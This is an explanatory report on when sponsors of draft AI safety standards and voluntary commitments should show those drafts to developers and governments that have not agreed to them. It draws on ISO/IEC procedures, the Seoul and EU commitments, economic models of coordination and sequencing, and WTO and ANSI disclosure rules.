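# When to Show Draft AI Safety Standards and Commitments to Developers and Governments That Have Not Agreed

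## What counts as a draft, and who is outside it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards and voluntary commitments set out how developers will test and secure their systems and decide whether to release them. Such a text often starts with a small group, either a few companies or a government and a few companies. The group then has to decide whether to show it to the rest of the industry while the wording is still open, or only after it has been signed. In September 2026, for instance, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg circulated a draft of what became the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety pledge, before the lunch at which six companies agreed to it. Microsoft and Amazon also had people at the lunch but did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays the story from Semafor and Politico, which relied on unnamed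 sources.

The *sponsor* is the party that writes a draft and seeks others' agreement to it. An *outsider* is a developer or government that has not agreed to the text, whether or not anyone asked it to. Many of the most important outsiders are *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

### Standards, commitments and codes

A *formal standard* is a technical document that a recognised standards body adopts under published procedures. Two of the best known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC (2026) Directives. Countries vote on ISO/IEC standards through their national standards bodies, and companies do not sign them. The closest equivalent to a signature is a pledge to supply experts for the drafting, which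 at least four or five national bodies must normally make before a project can start. A frontier developer usually joins the drafting by having its national body appoint one of its staff as an expert, because ISO/IEC give outside organisations liaison status only if they are not-for-profit. Once a standard is published, a company can choose whether to follow it unless a law or a customer requires it to.

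A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law obliges a developer to make. Seven companies made one in July 2023, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The following May, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. As a last resort, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The text contains no penalty, so a company that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation.

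Signing a *code of practice* is voluntary, but the code is backed by a law. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to give developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company joins when someone senior enough to bind it signs a form. The company can then rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission, the EU's executive, focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the code. A signatory may opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties that chapter covers. It may also withdraw from the code at any time.

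A developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act. It has to show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Refusing the Seoul commitments has no comparable consequences, so the number of signatures on one text is a poor basis for judging the other.

### The stages of a draft

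A text typically begins as a set of principles, then becomes a full draft and later a near-final one. After signature, it may also admit later joiners, which treaty lawyers call accession. Outsiders can change less at each stage. Formal standards show this most clearly because ISO and IEC have written rules for each stage. The participating members in the table are the national bodies that take an active part in a committee and vote in it.

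| Stage | ISO/IEC document | Formal step | What a national body can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | New work item proposal, with an outline or a first working draft | Vote of 8 to 12 weeks; two-thirds of the participating members voting must approve | Whether the project goes ahead, and its scope |
| Full draft | Committee draft | Comments for 8 to 16 weeks | Any technical content |
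| Full draft, at the vote | Enquiry draft | Vote of 12 weeks | Technical content, if the committee accepts the change |
| Near-final draft | Final draft International Standard | Vote of 6 weeks | Nothing except errors |
| Adopted text | Published standard | Later review | The next edition |

Committees decide by consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must respond to every comment, and its leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition. The leadership need not succeed, so an objector can be heard and can appeal but cannot veto the draft. At the enquiry and final votes, approval requires two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A "no" without technical reasons does not count, and nobody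 may vote "yes" on condition of a change, so a country that wants different wording at that point has to vote against the draft and give its technical reasons.

Sponsors of a voluntary commitment owe outsiders none of this. The stages still matter because they affect what an outsider can hope to change. While the text is only principles, an outsider can argue about what the agreement should cover, or whether there should be one. In a full draft, it can contest definitions and numbers. By the near-final stage, many clauses are concessions that sponsors have traded with one another, and reopening one threatens the rest, so an outsider that first reads the text then can realistically hope only for a correction, a later deadline or a clarifying footnote.

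A signed text can still leave important terms undecided. The Seoul signatories left risk thresholds to the safety framework that each company would write afterwards. A company that joined such a text late could not change its wording but could set its own thresholds as freely as the founders set theirs.

Companies can join the EU code on similar terms. There is no deadline, and a newcomer can drop chapters but cannot edit them. Joining puts it in a better position for the next version, because the European Commission says it will share any updates with signatories for their consideration, and because signatories sit in a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that works on applying the code coherently. For a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, the Commission set a cut-off of 27 July 2026 for companies that wanted to be on the published list of initial signatories,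 so a company that joins later loses some publicity.

### Four kinds of outsider

Suppose three developers draft a clause that bars signatories from releasing a model above a certain capability level until an outside auditor has tested it. Four kinds of outsiders will read the clause, each looking for different things.

When *nobody invited* a developer or government, the first thing it learns from the draft is that others have been deciding without it. It may object even if it already does what the clause requires. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which is a security agreement and not a safety standard. China was not among them. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, asked about the declaration, said China opposed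 closed and exclusive groupings in the field ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI). Her complaint was about membership, which an invitation might resolve but redrafting clauses would not.

The *invited and undecided* developer reads the draft to judge the burden of signing. It wants to know who counts as an auditor, how many weeks the test takes and whether its closest competitor will be bound too. The wording affects this outsider more than any other, since a shorter test or a narrower definition can determine whether it signs. It also has a reason to wait, because the value of signing depends on who else signs.

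An *opposed* outsider can read the same clause as an early warning, which gives it time to take its objection to someone more powerful than the sponsors. In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington were considering an industry body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others saw the plan. In mid-August Zuckerberg told President Trump in a call that he opposed it, according to Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a report by Politico. That sequence fits sponsors' fear of early disclosure, but it does not establish that seeing the plan caused the call, since Zuckerberg could have objected on hearsay alone.

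Another outsider is the *government whose companies would be affected*. It cannot sign a pledge between companies, but the audit clause could lead to a foreign inspector entering a laboratory on its territory. Under the Seoul text, companies should set their risk thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate" and share with them details too sensitive to publish. The British and South Korean governments announced that text, but it also gave the Chinese government a role, because one of the sixteen signatories was Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer. A government in this position may resist wording that its own companies like, and unlike a rival developer, it can do so by legislating or by instructing those companies.

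These positions are hard to tell apart from the outside, and they change. A company that attends a signing but does not sign may be undecided or opposed. Meta opposed the FINRA-style plan in August and was sponsoring a different text by the end of September.

### How widely, and in what order

Sponsors can choose among four levels of disclosure for a draft. Under *sponsors only*, they share it with no one else. In *confidential circulation*, they give it to chosen outsiders on the understanding that they will not pass it on. In a *late preview*, they show outsiders a near-final text shortly before signing. Under *publication*, anyone may read the draft. The first three levels depend on the people who hold copies not sharing them further.

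*Sequencing* is a separate decision about whom the sponsors approach first and when they ask each party to sign. Rival executives saw the White House Accord in private before the lunch, and the public saw it only afterwards, when Trump posted it online. An ISO/IEC working group is likewise closed to the public. It admits only registered experts and guests, who may attend up to two meetings, but the experts can come from competing companies and see the text from the first working draft.

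The EU code is among the more open cases. Independent experts wrote it in collaboration with more than 1,400 stakeholders, according to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. But publishing a draft in full doesn't settle the order in which people learn of it. A sponsor can post a draft on its website and call its main competitor last, or brief one government a month before publication.

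### Drafts are not safety reports

The case for openness about a draft agreement, which sets out what its sponsors would promise, differs from the case for openness about a model that a company has built or is about to build. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a developer might disclose before it trains a frontier model, including the training dates, computing power, expected capabilities and data centre locations. Companies may regard much of this as commercially sensitive, because a competitor could infer costs and release dates from it. Belfield proposes publishing part of the information and giving a fuller version to trusted parties such as home governments. He argues that disclosure to governments or the public should not raise competition-law concerns, but that direct private exchange between competitors may, unless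 they limit it to what is necessary or route it through a third party.

Many draft agreements begin as private exchanges between competitors. A draft need not contain anyone's costs or launch dates, which makes it easier to circulate than a training plan, but it can still reveal sensitive information. If sponsors set a capability threshold just above their best current model, for example, the threshold reveals roughly how capable that model is. Meeting to write standards can also create legal problems. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

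Reports of safety incidents are another separate category, because two parties can exchange them without agreeing on any standard. In September 2026, the United States and China discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the channel was not yet in operation by mid-November.

### Three outcomes

Whether a sponsor chose the right time to show a draft depends on its goal. *Coordination among sponsors* means that the parties who started the draft agree on a common text and keep to it. *Opposition* means anything outsiders do against the text, such as criticizing it publicly, lobbying against it or making a competing proposal. The way sponsors coordinate can increase opposition, for example when they agree quickly in private and outsiders object to the secrecy.

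*Uptake* covers both who signs and how fully they implement the text, which need to be measured separately. In the EU code's first year of legal effect, from August 2025, the European Commission did not consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they had yet to implement everything, and it could impose fines only from 2 August 2026. A signature from the summer of 2025 was therefore evidence of an intention to implement the code. The Accord also had a gap between signing and implementation. On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, its six companies and the White House were still setting deadlines: the end of that month for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

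Neither half of uptake shows by itself that circulating a draft achieved anything. A developer that read the EU code early and later signed it may have signed only for the lighter enforcement that signatories get. Evidence that the early reading influenced the decision would include a clause that the sponsors changed at the developer's request, or a refusal that the developer withdrew after the change.

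## When does showing a draft to outsiders help its sponsors?

Sponsors must choose how widely to show a draft before anyone can know whether an early reading will change a developer's decision, so they have to reason from what each outsider would gain by signing, staying out or fighting the text. Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1980s, for companies choosing a technical standard, suppliers dealing with competing shops and buyers who need several sellers to agree. Their models lead to different conclusions about secrecy, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what an outsider can do with the information.

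### A pledge among three developers

In an invented example, developers A, B and C are each deciding whether to sign a safety pledge. A developer that signs loses 4 through staff time and delayed releases. Each signature is worth 3 to every developer, including the one that signs, because an accident at any of them would hurt them all. If all three sign, each gains a further 3, perhaps because governments then accept the pledge in place of a stricter law.

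| Number of rivals that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 8 | 6 |

"All sign" is stable, because a developer that pulled out would drop from 8 to 6. "None sign" is also stable, because a developer that signed alone would get −1 instead of 0. No other combination is stable. If only two have signed, each would do better to withdraw, and the remaining developer would do better to join. The same pledge can leave everyone with 8 or everyone with 0, depending on what the developers expect of one another.

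Having the parties sign one at a time and in public removes the bad outcome. C moves last, after seeing what A and B did. It signs if both have signed, since it then gets 8 rather than 6, and otherwise refuses. B can predict this, so if A has signed, B signs too, because bringing C in gives B 8 and losing C gives it 3. A can predict both responses, so it signs and gets 8 rather than 0.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner proved a general version of this in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, firms decide one after another whether to leave an old technical standard for a new one, and each gains more from switching when more of the others switch. If every firm would rather have the whole industry on the new standard than on the old one, and all of them know this, they all switch.

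Now suppose that the three developers decide without seeing one another's choices, and each thinks that any given rival will sign with probability p, independently of the other. Signing costs a developer 4 and is certain to return 3, for a net loss of 1. It returns another 3 only if both rivals sign, so a developer signs only if 3p² is greater than 1, which means p must be above about 0.58. A developer that thinks each rival has a 50% chance of signing will therefore refuse, even though it would gain from full agreement. With six developers and the same numbers, the threshold rises to about 0.80. If signing cost 3.5 instead of 4, the threshold for three developers would fall to about 0.41.

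This example is about seeing signatures rather than a draft, but C has to read the terms before it can commit to them or tell A and B which ones it would accept. Openness also stops working if the extra 3 disappears. Each developer would then lose 1 by signing, whatever its rivals did, so C would refuse even after watching A and B sign. Publicity couldn't move them from 0 each to the 5 each they would all prefer. Sponsors who expect a published draft to build momentum are assuming that signing becomes more attractive to a developer as others sign.

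### When developers don't know what the others want

Farrell and Saloner's 1985 result depends on each firm knowing that the rest favour the new standard. They also studied two firms that each know only their own preferences. A firm that strongly favours the new standard switches at once, and one that strongly dislikes it never does. A firm in between waits, and switches only if the other firm has. If both firms are in between, neither switches, though both would be better off if they switched together. Farrell and Saloner called this *excess inertia*.

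In a version of the model where the firms can talk before deciding, without binding themselves, talking solves the problem for two hesitant firms because each learns that the other is willing to switch. But it makes a switch less likely when only one firm wants it, even if that firm would gain more than the other would lose. That firm might have started the switch in the hope that the other would follow, but it holds back once it hears that the other is reluctant.

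Circulating a draft is much like this kind of talk, so it should help most with undecided developers that doubt one another, and least with a reluctant developer that would have agreed if its rivals had already signed the text when it first saw it.

Timing also matters because companies have already invested in existing methods. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers users who arrive over time, when many people already use an old technology. The first users to adopt a new one suffer disproportionately from incompatibility because few others use it yet, which can make the industry too slow to switch, a problem called excess inertia. If the new technology catches on, it strands the people who chose the old one, so the industry can also switch too readily. Announcing a product before it is ready can determine whether it is adopted, because some users wait for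 it instead of adding to the old technology's user base. An incumbent can respond with a temporary price cut, which may keep the newcomer out permanently.

Something similar could happen with a draft safety standard. A developer that reads it before building its own testing programme might wait and build to the draft, whereas one that reads it a year later would have to pay for testing twice. Early notice also gives a competing sponsor time to write a rival text with easier terms, which would be the counterpart of the price cut. The comparison is weaker in one respect, since users wait for a new product they want, while a developer that expects a costly rule may hurry to release models before it applies.

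### Offers that other signatories cannot see

Sponsors often negotiate with developers one at a time, so each developer must guess what the sponsors have promised the others. Segal (1999) gives a general model of this situation in *Contracting with Externalities*. One party, the principal, makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to several agents. Each agent's benefit depends on the other agents' deals as well as its own, and money can pass in either direction. For a safety pledge, the principal would be the sponsor, a deal would be a signature, and the money would be any concession, such as a longer deadline.

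Suppose first that everyone can see every offer. If x is the full set of deals, agent i receives uᵢ(x) minus its payment tᵢ. It accepts if this is at least as much as it would get if it alone refused. The principal raises each payment until the agent is indifferent, so her profit equals the total gain to all parties minus the sum of what each agent would get if it alone refused.

She can therefore profit by making refusal less attractive. If the others' deals don't affect a refuser, she chooses what is best for the whole group. If their deals benefit a refuser, she signs up too few agents, and if their deals harm a refuser, she signs up too many. Segal proves these last two results assuming that the total gain depends only on the total amount of trade and that all agents trade in the same units.

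When offers are private, each agent sees only its own. Segal assumes that an agent who receives a surprising offer still believes the others received the offers it expected them to get. In one of his examples, a supplier sells to two competing firms, with no costs and a market price equal to 1 minus the total quantity sold. The supplier and the two firms together earn the most when the total quantity is one half, for instance when each firm buys a quarter, and the price is then one half. But once the first firm has bought its quarter, the supplier and the second firm can gain by trading three eighths instead of a quarter. The price then falls to three eighths and the first firm's revenue drops from 0.125 to about 0.094, so a firm that foresees this will pay less at the outset.

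McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, examined whether suppliers could remove that fear with a nondiscrimination clause, which promises a firm terms as good as its rivals get. They showed that such clauses generally fail, even when the firms are alike, and suggested that this is why suppliers adopt cruder commitments such as exclusive deals and rigid, uniform franchise contracts.

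A developer could have the same worry about a pledge. It might accept a ten-week outside audit because it expects its main competitor to accept one too, then learn that a side letter gave the competitor a four-week audit. Here the crude commitment is a single published text for all signatories, which helps only if the sponsors also publish amendments and exemptions.

Segal also shows that public and private offers lead to the same agreement if the others' signatures are worth the same to a developer whether or not it signs. In the three-developer example, this is true of the 3 from each signature but not of the extra 3 for unanimity, which only signatories collect. For identical agents who each say yes or no, Segal shows that when signatures are worth more to fellow signatories than to a holdout, private offers bring no more agreement than public ones and may bring less. With public offers,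 the principal can charge every signatory for the value that a new signature adds. With private offers, the existing signatories have already agreed to terms based on a guess about who else will sign, so she can't charge them more when she recruits another.

The opposite case could arise in AI if a pledge made signatories hold back each new model for ninety days. A holdout would win customers while its rivals waited, so it would gain more from their signatures than a fellow signatory would. Segal's results imply that private offers could then bring in more signatories than public ones. A principal who makes public offers keeps the group small, because each extra signature makes refusal more attractive and so raises what she must offer every signatory. Even then, the principal never does better with private offers than she could by committing in public. If secrecy increases the total gain,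 the other parties receive the increase.

### Favouring the first to sign

Sponsors may also offer some developers better terms than others. Segal's *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) studies what changes when a principal is not allowed to offer agents different terms, or to steer them towards the outcome she prefers. The effects of these restrictions depend on whether an agent becomes more or less eager to sign as others sign. The three-developer example can illustrate the "divide and conquer" tactic in Segal's subtitle.

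Suppose a sponsor gives A and B concessions worth slightly more than 1 each. Signing is now better for both of them whatever anyone else does. C can see this, so it expects two signatures and signs without a concession. The sponsor has given up a little over 2 to secure an agreement worth 24 in total, and "none sign" is no longer stable even if the decisions stay hidden. But if the sponsor conceals the concessions, C is back to guessing whether A and B will sign.

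Approaching parties one at a time can also hurt them. Segal's 1999 paper describes an established seller who asks buyers to promise not to buy from a newcomer. Each promise makes the newcomer less likely to enter the market, which hurts the other buyers. If the buyers decide at the same time, they may all refuse, which they would all prefer. If they decide in turn, the seller may be able to get every promise without paying. Developers could face the same problem if a safety pledge also kept a competitor out of the market. An uninvited developer that sees its rivals sign such a pledge one by one can't infer from their signatures that the terms are good for the industry.

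### Whom to approach first

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, addressed this question in *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996). According to Münster and Reisinger (2026), his cases range from land acquisitions to political endorsements, and in each the lead negotiator had to decide whether to approach the "harder" or the "easier" parties first. Sebenius offers a method rather than a mathematical model. The negotiator starts with the party whose agreement matters most and is hardest to get, asks whose earlier agreement would make that party more likely to say yes, and repeats the question until reaching someone who is open to an approach now.

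The method assumes that some parties follow the lead of others and that the negotiator knows who follows whom. It can lead a sponsor to delay bringing in its closest ally, because a developer that distrusts that ally as a rival may lose interest when it sees the ally's name on a draft, before it reads the clauses.

Formal models differ on whether to begin with the stronger party. *Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities*, by Münster and Reisinger, considers a principal who bargains with two agents whose deals affect each other, and finds that the joint gain is greatest when the principal begins with the stronger bargainer. An earlier draft of the paper describes two distortions behind this result. In the first negotiation, the principal and the agent take only partial account of the interests of the agent still to come, and they take less account of them the smaller the principal's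 share of the second deal. In the second negotiation, the principal and the remaining agent ignore the interests of the agent who has already settled. Leaving the weaker agent until last gives the principal a larger share of the second deal, which reduces the distortion in the first.

A principal negotiating with two agents in turn chooses the more efficient order when each deal harms the other agent, but Münster and Reisinger find that she often prefers the less efficient order when each deal benefits the other agent. If developers benefit from one another's safety measures, a sponsor may therefore profit from approaching the strongest developer later, even though approaching it first would be better for the group.

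Krasteva and Yildirim derive a different rule in *Payoff Uncertainty, Bargaining Power, and the Strategic Sequencing of Bilateral Negotiations*. In their model, a buyer wants two goods from two sellers, the goods are worth more together, and the payoffs are uncertain. When the order matters, the buyer begins with the weaker seller if the two differ widely in bargaining power, and with the stronger if both are strong bargainers. So a sponsor has no general reason to begin with the largest developer or the friendliest one.

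A sponsor can gain by hiding the order in which it negotiates with outsiders. Suppose a pledge is useless without both B and C. Once B has agreed and the sponsor has used up its concessions, C can hold out for more. *Fooling all of the people some of the time* (Noe and Wang, 2004) models a buyer who needs highly complementary goods from several sellers and can keep the order of the talks confidential. In some equilibria the buyer chooses the order at random, so no seller can be sure of being last. The buyer can then do better than in public negotiations or with a predictable order. The buyer's optimal amount of uncertainty is smaller when the sellers have more total bargaining power.

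*On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations* similarly finds that private talks are at least as good as public ones for a buyer who visits two sellers in turn. For complementary goods, secrecy is more likely to be valuable when the sellers have a lot of bargaining power, their offers expire quickly or the goods are only weak complements.

These results seem to contradict Segal's finding that the principal never gains from secrecy, but the bargaining differs. Segal's principal makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so the last agent cannot demand more, while Noe and Wang's sellers have bargaining power. A sponsor's choice between public and private signing depends on whether developers are more likely to refuse because they doubt that others will sign, or to hold out because they know that everyone else already has. Public signing reduces the doubt but makes holding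 out easier. In either case, any benefit from secrecy comes from hiding who has agreed so far, which a sponsor can do while showing everyone the text.

### When early notice lets an outsider kill the agreement

In the models so far, the worst an outsider can do is refuse, but real outsiders can do more. Isaias Chaves, an economist at Northwestern University, studies bargaining in front of an audience that can interrupt at a cost. In his example, two companies are negotiating a merger when another buyer takes an interest and starts a bidding war.

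The three-developer example can include this danger. Suppose A and B have already bound themselves to each other. If they show C a finished text, C signs with probability 0.3. If they consult C early, it has time to try to stop the agreement, for instance by persuading a government to block it, and it succeeds with probability q. If the agreement survives, C signs with probability 0.8. A gets 8 if C signs, 2 if C stays out and 0 if C stops the agreement.

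If A and B wait, A can expect 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2, which is 3.8. If they consult C early, A can expect (1 − q) × (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2), or (1 − q) × 6.8. Consulting C early is better for A only if q is below about 0.44. Changing just one of the other numbers moves this limit a good deal.

| Change to the example | A's payoff if it waits | A's payoff from early disclosure if the agreement survives | Early disclosure pays if q is below |
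|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 6.8 | 0.44 |
| Early consultation raises C's chance of signing only to 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 0.24 |
| C would sign a finished text with probability 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 0.18 |
| The agreement without C is worth 5 to A instead of 2 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.20 |
| The agreement without C is worth nothing to A | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.63 |
| C's requested changes cut the full agreement's value to A from 8 to 6 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 0.27 |

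Sponsors that can do well without C should therefore be more cautious about showing it a draft, while sponsors that need C can tolerate a high risk of sabotage. The table also assumes that C won't see the draft if A and B wait. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of the draft leaking to C, and that C then kills the agreement with the same probability q. The limit rises from 0.44 to about 0.61, because waiting gives less protection. If a leak is certain, waiting gives no protection, so A and B might as well consult C.

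With the original payoffs, C has no reason to kill the agreement, because it collects 6 from A's and B's signatures without signing anything. An outsider has reason to fight an agreement only if it would be worse off than with no agreement, whether it signs or not. That could happen if customers began to treat developers that hadn't signed as unsafe, and if C would lose more by signing than the 12 it would gain. Sponsors can therefore reduce q by changing the text as well as by hiding it. Dropping a clause that penalises non-signatories, for example, would give C less reason to fight, but also less reason to sign.

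### Start with the most willing, or with everyone?

Sponsors also have to decide how many parties they want at the start. Political scientists describe this as a choice between a broad agreement, with many members, and a deep one, which makes its members do much more than they would have anyway.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for starting with the states most willing to cooperate and admitting others over time. In their model, all members cooperate at the same level, so reluctant members lower that level if they help to set it from the start. A small founding group can agree on a demanding level and admit other states as their preferences move closer to the group's.

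Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between how many states join and how much they commit to comes from requiring every member to adopt the same policy. If members can make different commitments, a reluctant state can join and promise a little without reducing what the keen states promise.

In another invented example, developers A, B and C would accept outside audits of up to twelve, eight and two weeks, respectively. If all must agree on one length, a pledge among the three will require only two weeks, while A and B alone could start with eight, which is the case for starting with a small group. If each developer may promise its own length, leaving C out gains nothing, because C's two-week promise doesn't shorten the audits A and B would accept.

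AI standards and commitments include both kinds of term. A ban on releasing a model until an auditor has tested it is hard to vary by company, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning applies. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own risk thresholds, which is closer to Gilligan's case. But a company that promises only what it already planned to do makes the agreement broader without making it deeper.

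Starting small has a further drawback in AI, because the developer least willing to sign may also be the one whose models pose the greatest risk. A strict agreement without that developer may achieve less than a weaker one that includes it.

This dispute is about who joins and when, so it leaves open who should read the draft. A and B could publish their eight-week clause while it was still open to comment, sign it without C and let C join later. They would still run the risk in the previous example, since C could use the time to fight the clause.

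### Where the models fit AI developers badly

All of these models assume that anyone who agrees to do something does it, but an AI developer can sign a pledge and then do little about it. Of the models' failed assumptions, this one most weakens the case for public signing. Suppose A sees both B and C sign but thinks each has only an even chance of carrying out the pledge. The chance that both do is 0.25, so A expects less than 1 from the extra 3 and refuses. Evidence that B and C had hired auditors would do more to persuade A than their signatures.

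The developers also differ from one another, whereas Segal's comparison of public and private offers for yes-or-no decisions requires agents that are alike in every relevant way. A release delay affects a company with a large technical lead differently from one trying to catch up, and these positions can change within months. A sponsor therefore can't apply a single threshold, such as 0.58, to all of them, and it may not know any of their true costs.

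Sponsors also can't easily pay for signatures. In Segal's model the parties can pay each other freely, but payments between competitors could raise antitrust problems. Most concessions in a safety pledge are changes to the text, and a longer deadline offered to B usually applies to A and C as well. AI sponsors therefore have a harder time than a supplier with separate contracts in using concessions to win the first two signatures so that the third party signs without any.

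The models also leave out what sponsors learn from a reader, because they set the subject of the bargain in advance. A developer that reads a draft audit clause may point out that no auditor can run the required test. If the sponsors correct the clause, the agreement becomes more valuable to everyone, including the sponsors. In the example with q, that would raise the payoff of 8, so early disclosure would be worthwhile even at a higher risk of sabotage. The developer can also ask for a change that merely makes the duty easier, which would lower that payoff. Sponsors may struggle to tell the two kinds of request apart when the developer knows more about testing than they do.

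Finally, most of the models cover a single agreement, while AI developers negotiate one text after another with the same competitors and governments. If A and B surprise C with a finished pledge this year, C may refuse to show them its own draft next year. A developer that kills one agreement after reading it in confidence will also probably not see the next draft early. That risk should make C less likely to sabotage an agreement than it would be in a single negotiation, provided it expects to need the others again.

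## What rules require drafts to be open to outsiders?

A government that writes a mandatory product rule usually has to let other countries comment on the draft first, and a recognised standards body has a similar duty for a formal standard. Companies that write a pledge among themselves rarely have this duty, although competition law gives them reasons to include their rivals.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must show | Who can comment, and for how long |
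|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO), Article 2.9 | Member governments | A proposed mandatory rule that may significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard | Other members, for a reasonable time (a WTO committee recommends 60 days) |
| WTO, Annex 3 | Standards bodies that have accepted its code | A draft standard, before adoption | Interested parties in any member country, for at least 60 days |
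| ISO/IEC enquiry | ISO and IEC committees | The enquiry draft | National bodies, for 12 weeks |
| CEN-CENELEC enquiry | Europe's main standards bodies | The draft European standard | National members, which gather comments at home, for 12 weeks |
| American National Standards Institute (ANSI) | Organisations that want its approval for a standard | The proposed standard | Anyone, for 30 to 60 days |

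### Trade law and private clubs

Both WTO provisions come from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the *TBT Agreement*), which is meant to stop countries from using product rules to keep out imports. In this treaty, a *technical regulation* is a mandatory product rule, and separate provisions cover voluntary standards.

Article 2.9 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government planning a regulation to announce the plan early, notify other members through the WTO's secretariat while it can still amend the text, supply copies on request and take written comments into account. In an urgent matter of safety, health, environmental protection or national security, the government may adopt the regulation first and notify the others afterwards.

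Annex 3 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is a code of good practice for voluntary standards. A standards body that accepts the code must publish its work programme at least twice a year, send the draft to any interested party that asks, and reply to comments on request. It may shorten the 60-day comment period if an urgent safety, health or environmental problem arises. Governments must ensure that their own central standards bodies comply. For non-governmental bodies, Article 4.1 requires governments to take only "such reasonable measures as may be available" to secure compliance (reproduced in Du, *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*).

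Neither Article 2.9 nor Annex 3 generally covers a private club of AI companies. Article 2.9 applies to requirements that governments make mandatory. Annex 3 is a code that would bind the club only if the club accepted it, and WTO members have long disagreed about whether a private group's requirements count as standards. The treaty also excludes services, so it may not cover a model that customers use over the internet. Foreign governments therefore had no clear right to read the draft of the White House Accord.

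That would change if a government made such a pledge a condition of selling AI products in its market, because the government would be proposing a regulation. If it demanded the pledge only from its own suppliers, the treaty's exclusion for government purchasing would apply, and other countries would still have no right under Article 2.9 to see the text.

### How an outsider gets to read a formal standard

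A developer outside an ISO or IEC committee normally first sees a standard as an enquiry draft. ISO sells this draft to the public, and many national bodies invite comments on it in their own countries. To get a clause changed, the developer has to persuade its national body to object.

CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, and in May 2026 it sent out one of them, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), for enquiry. An American developer outside the committee could then read the draft and send comments to a national standards body.

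For example, DIN, the German standards body, released an earlier JTC 21 draft on quality management on 20 February 2026. It took comments until 20 April and charged from €149.80 for a copy, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A frontier developer can easily afford the fee, but it may put off a small charity or an academic.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote and save the comments for the next version. An outsider that first reads a draft at enquiry may therefore be entitled to comment but unable to change the first edition. Experts from ANEC, a European consumer organisation, avoided this problem with the quality management standard because they had contributed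 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

That standard seems to have had a final vote after all. CEN's catalogue record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. The route the risk management draft takes will determine whether people who commented on it can change its first edition.

ANSI accredits American organisations that write standards, and approves their texts as American National Standards if the organisations follow its rules. They must announce each project when it starts, admit anyone whom the standard would directly and materially affect, and prevent any single interest from dominating the work. The public gets 30 days to comment if ANSI can print the full text in its bulletin, 45 if readers can obtain it electronically within a day, and 60 otherwise. The organisation must respond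 to objections and offer an appeal. These rules don't apply to a consortium that publishes a document without seeking ANSI's approval.

### Publishing a text to start a standard

These procedures generally give the wider public a say only after a committee has produced a full text. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a pilot project to involve people sooner, using what it calls "zero drafts". NIST collects ideas from the public, writes a preliminary text and passes it to a private standards body, whose committee can change anything in it.

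The first topics included documenting models and datasets and testing AI systems. NIST published an outline on testing in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September, so at that point outsiders could criticise the structure but did not have a full draft.

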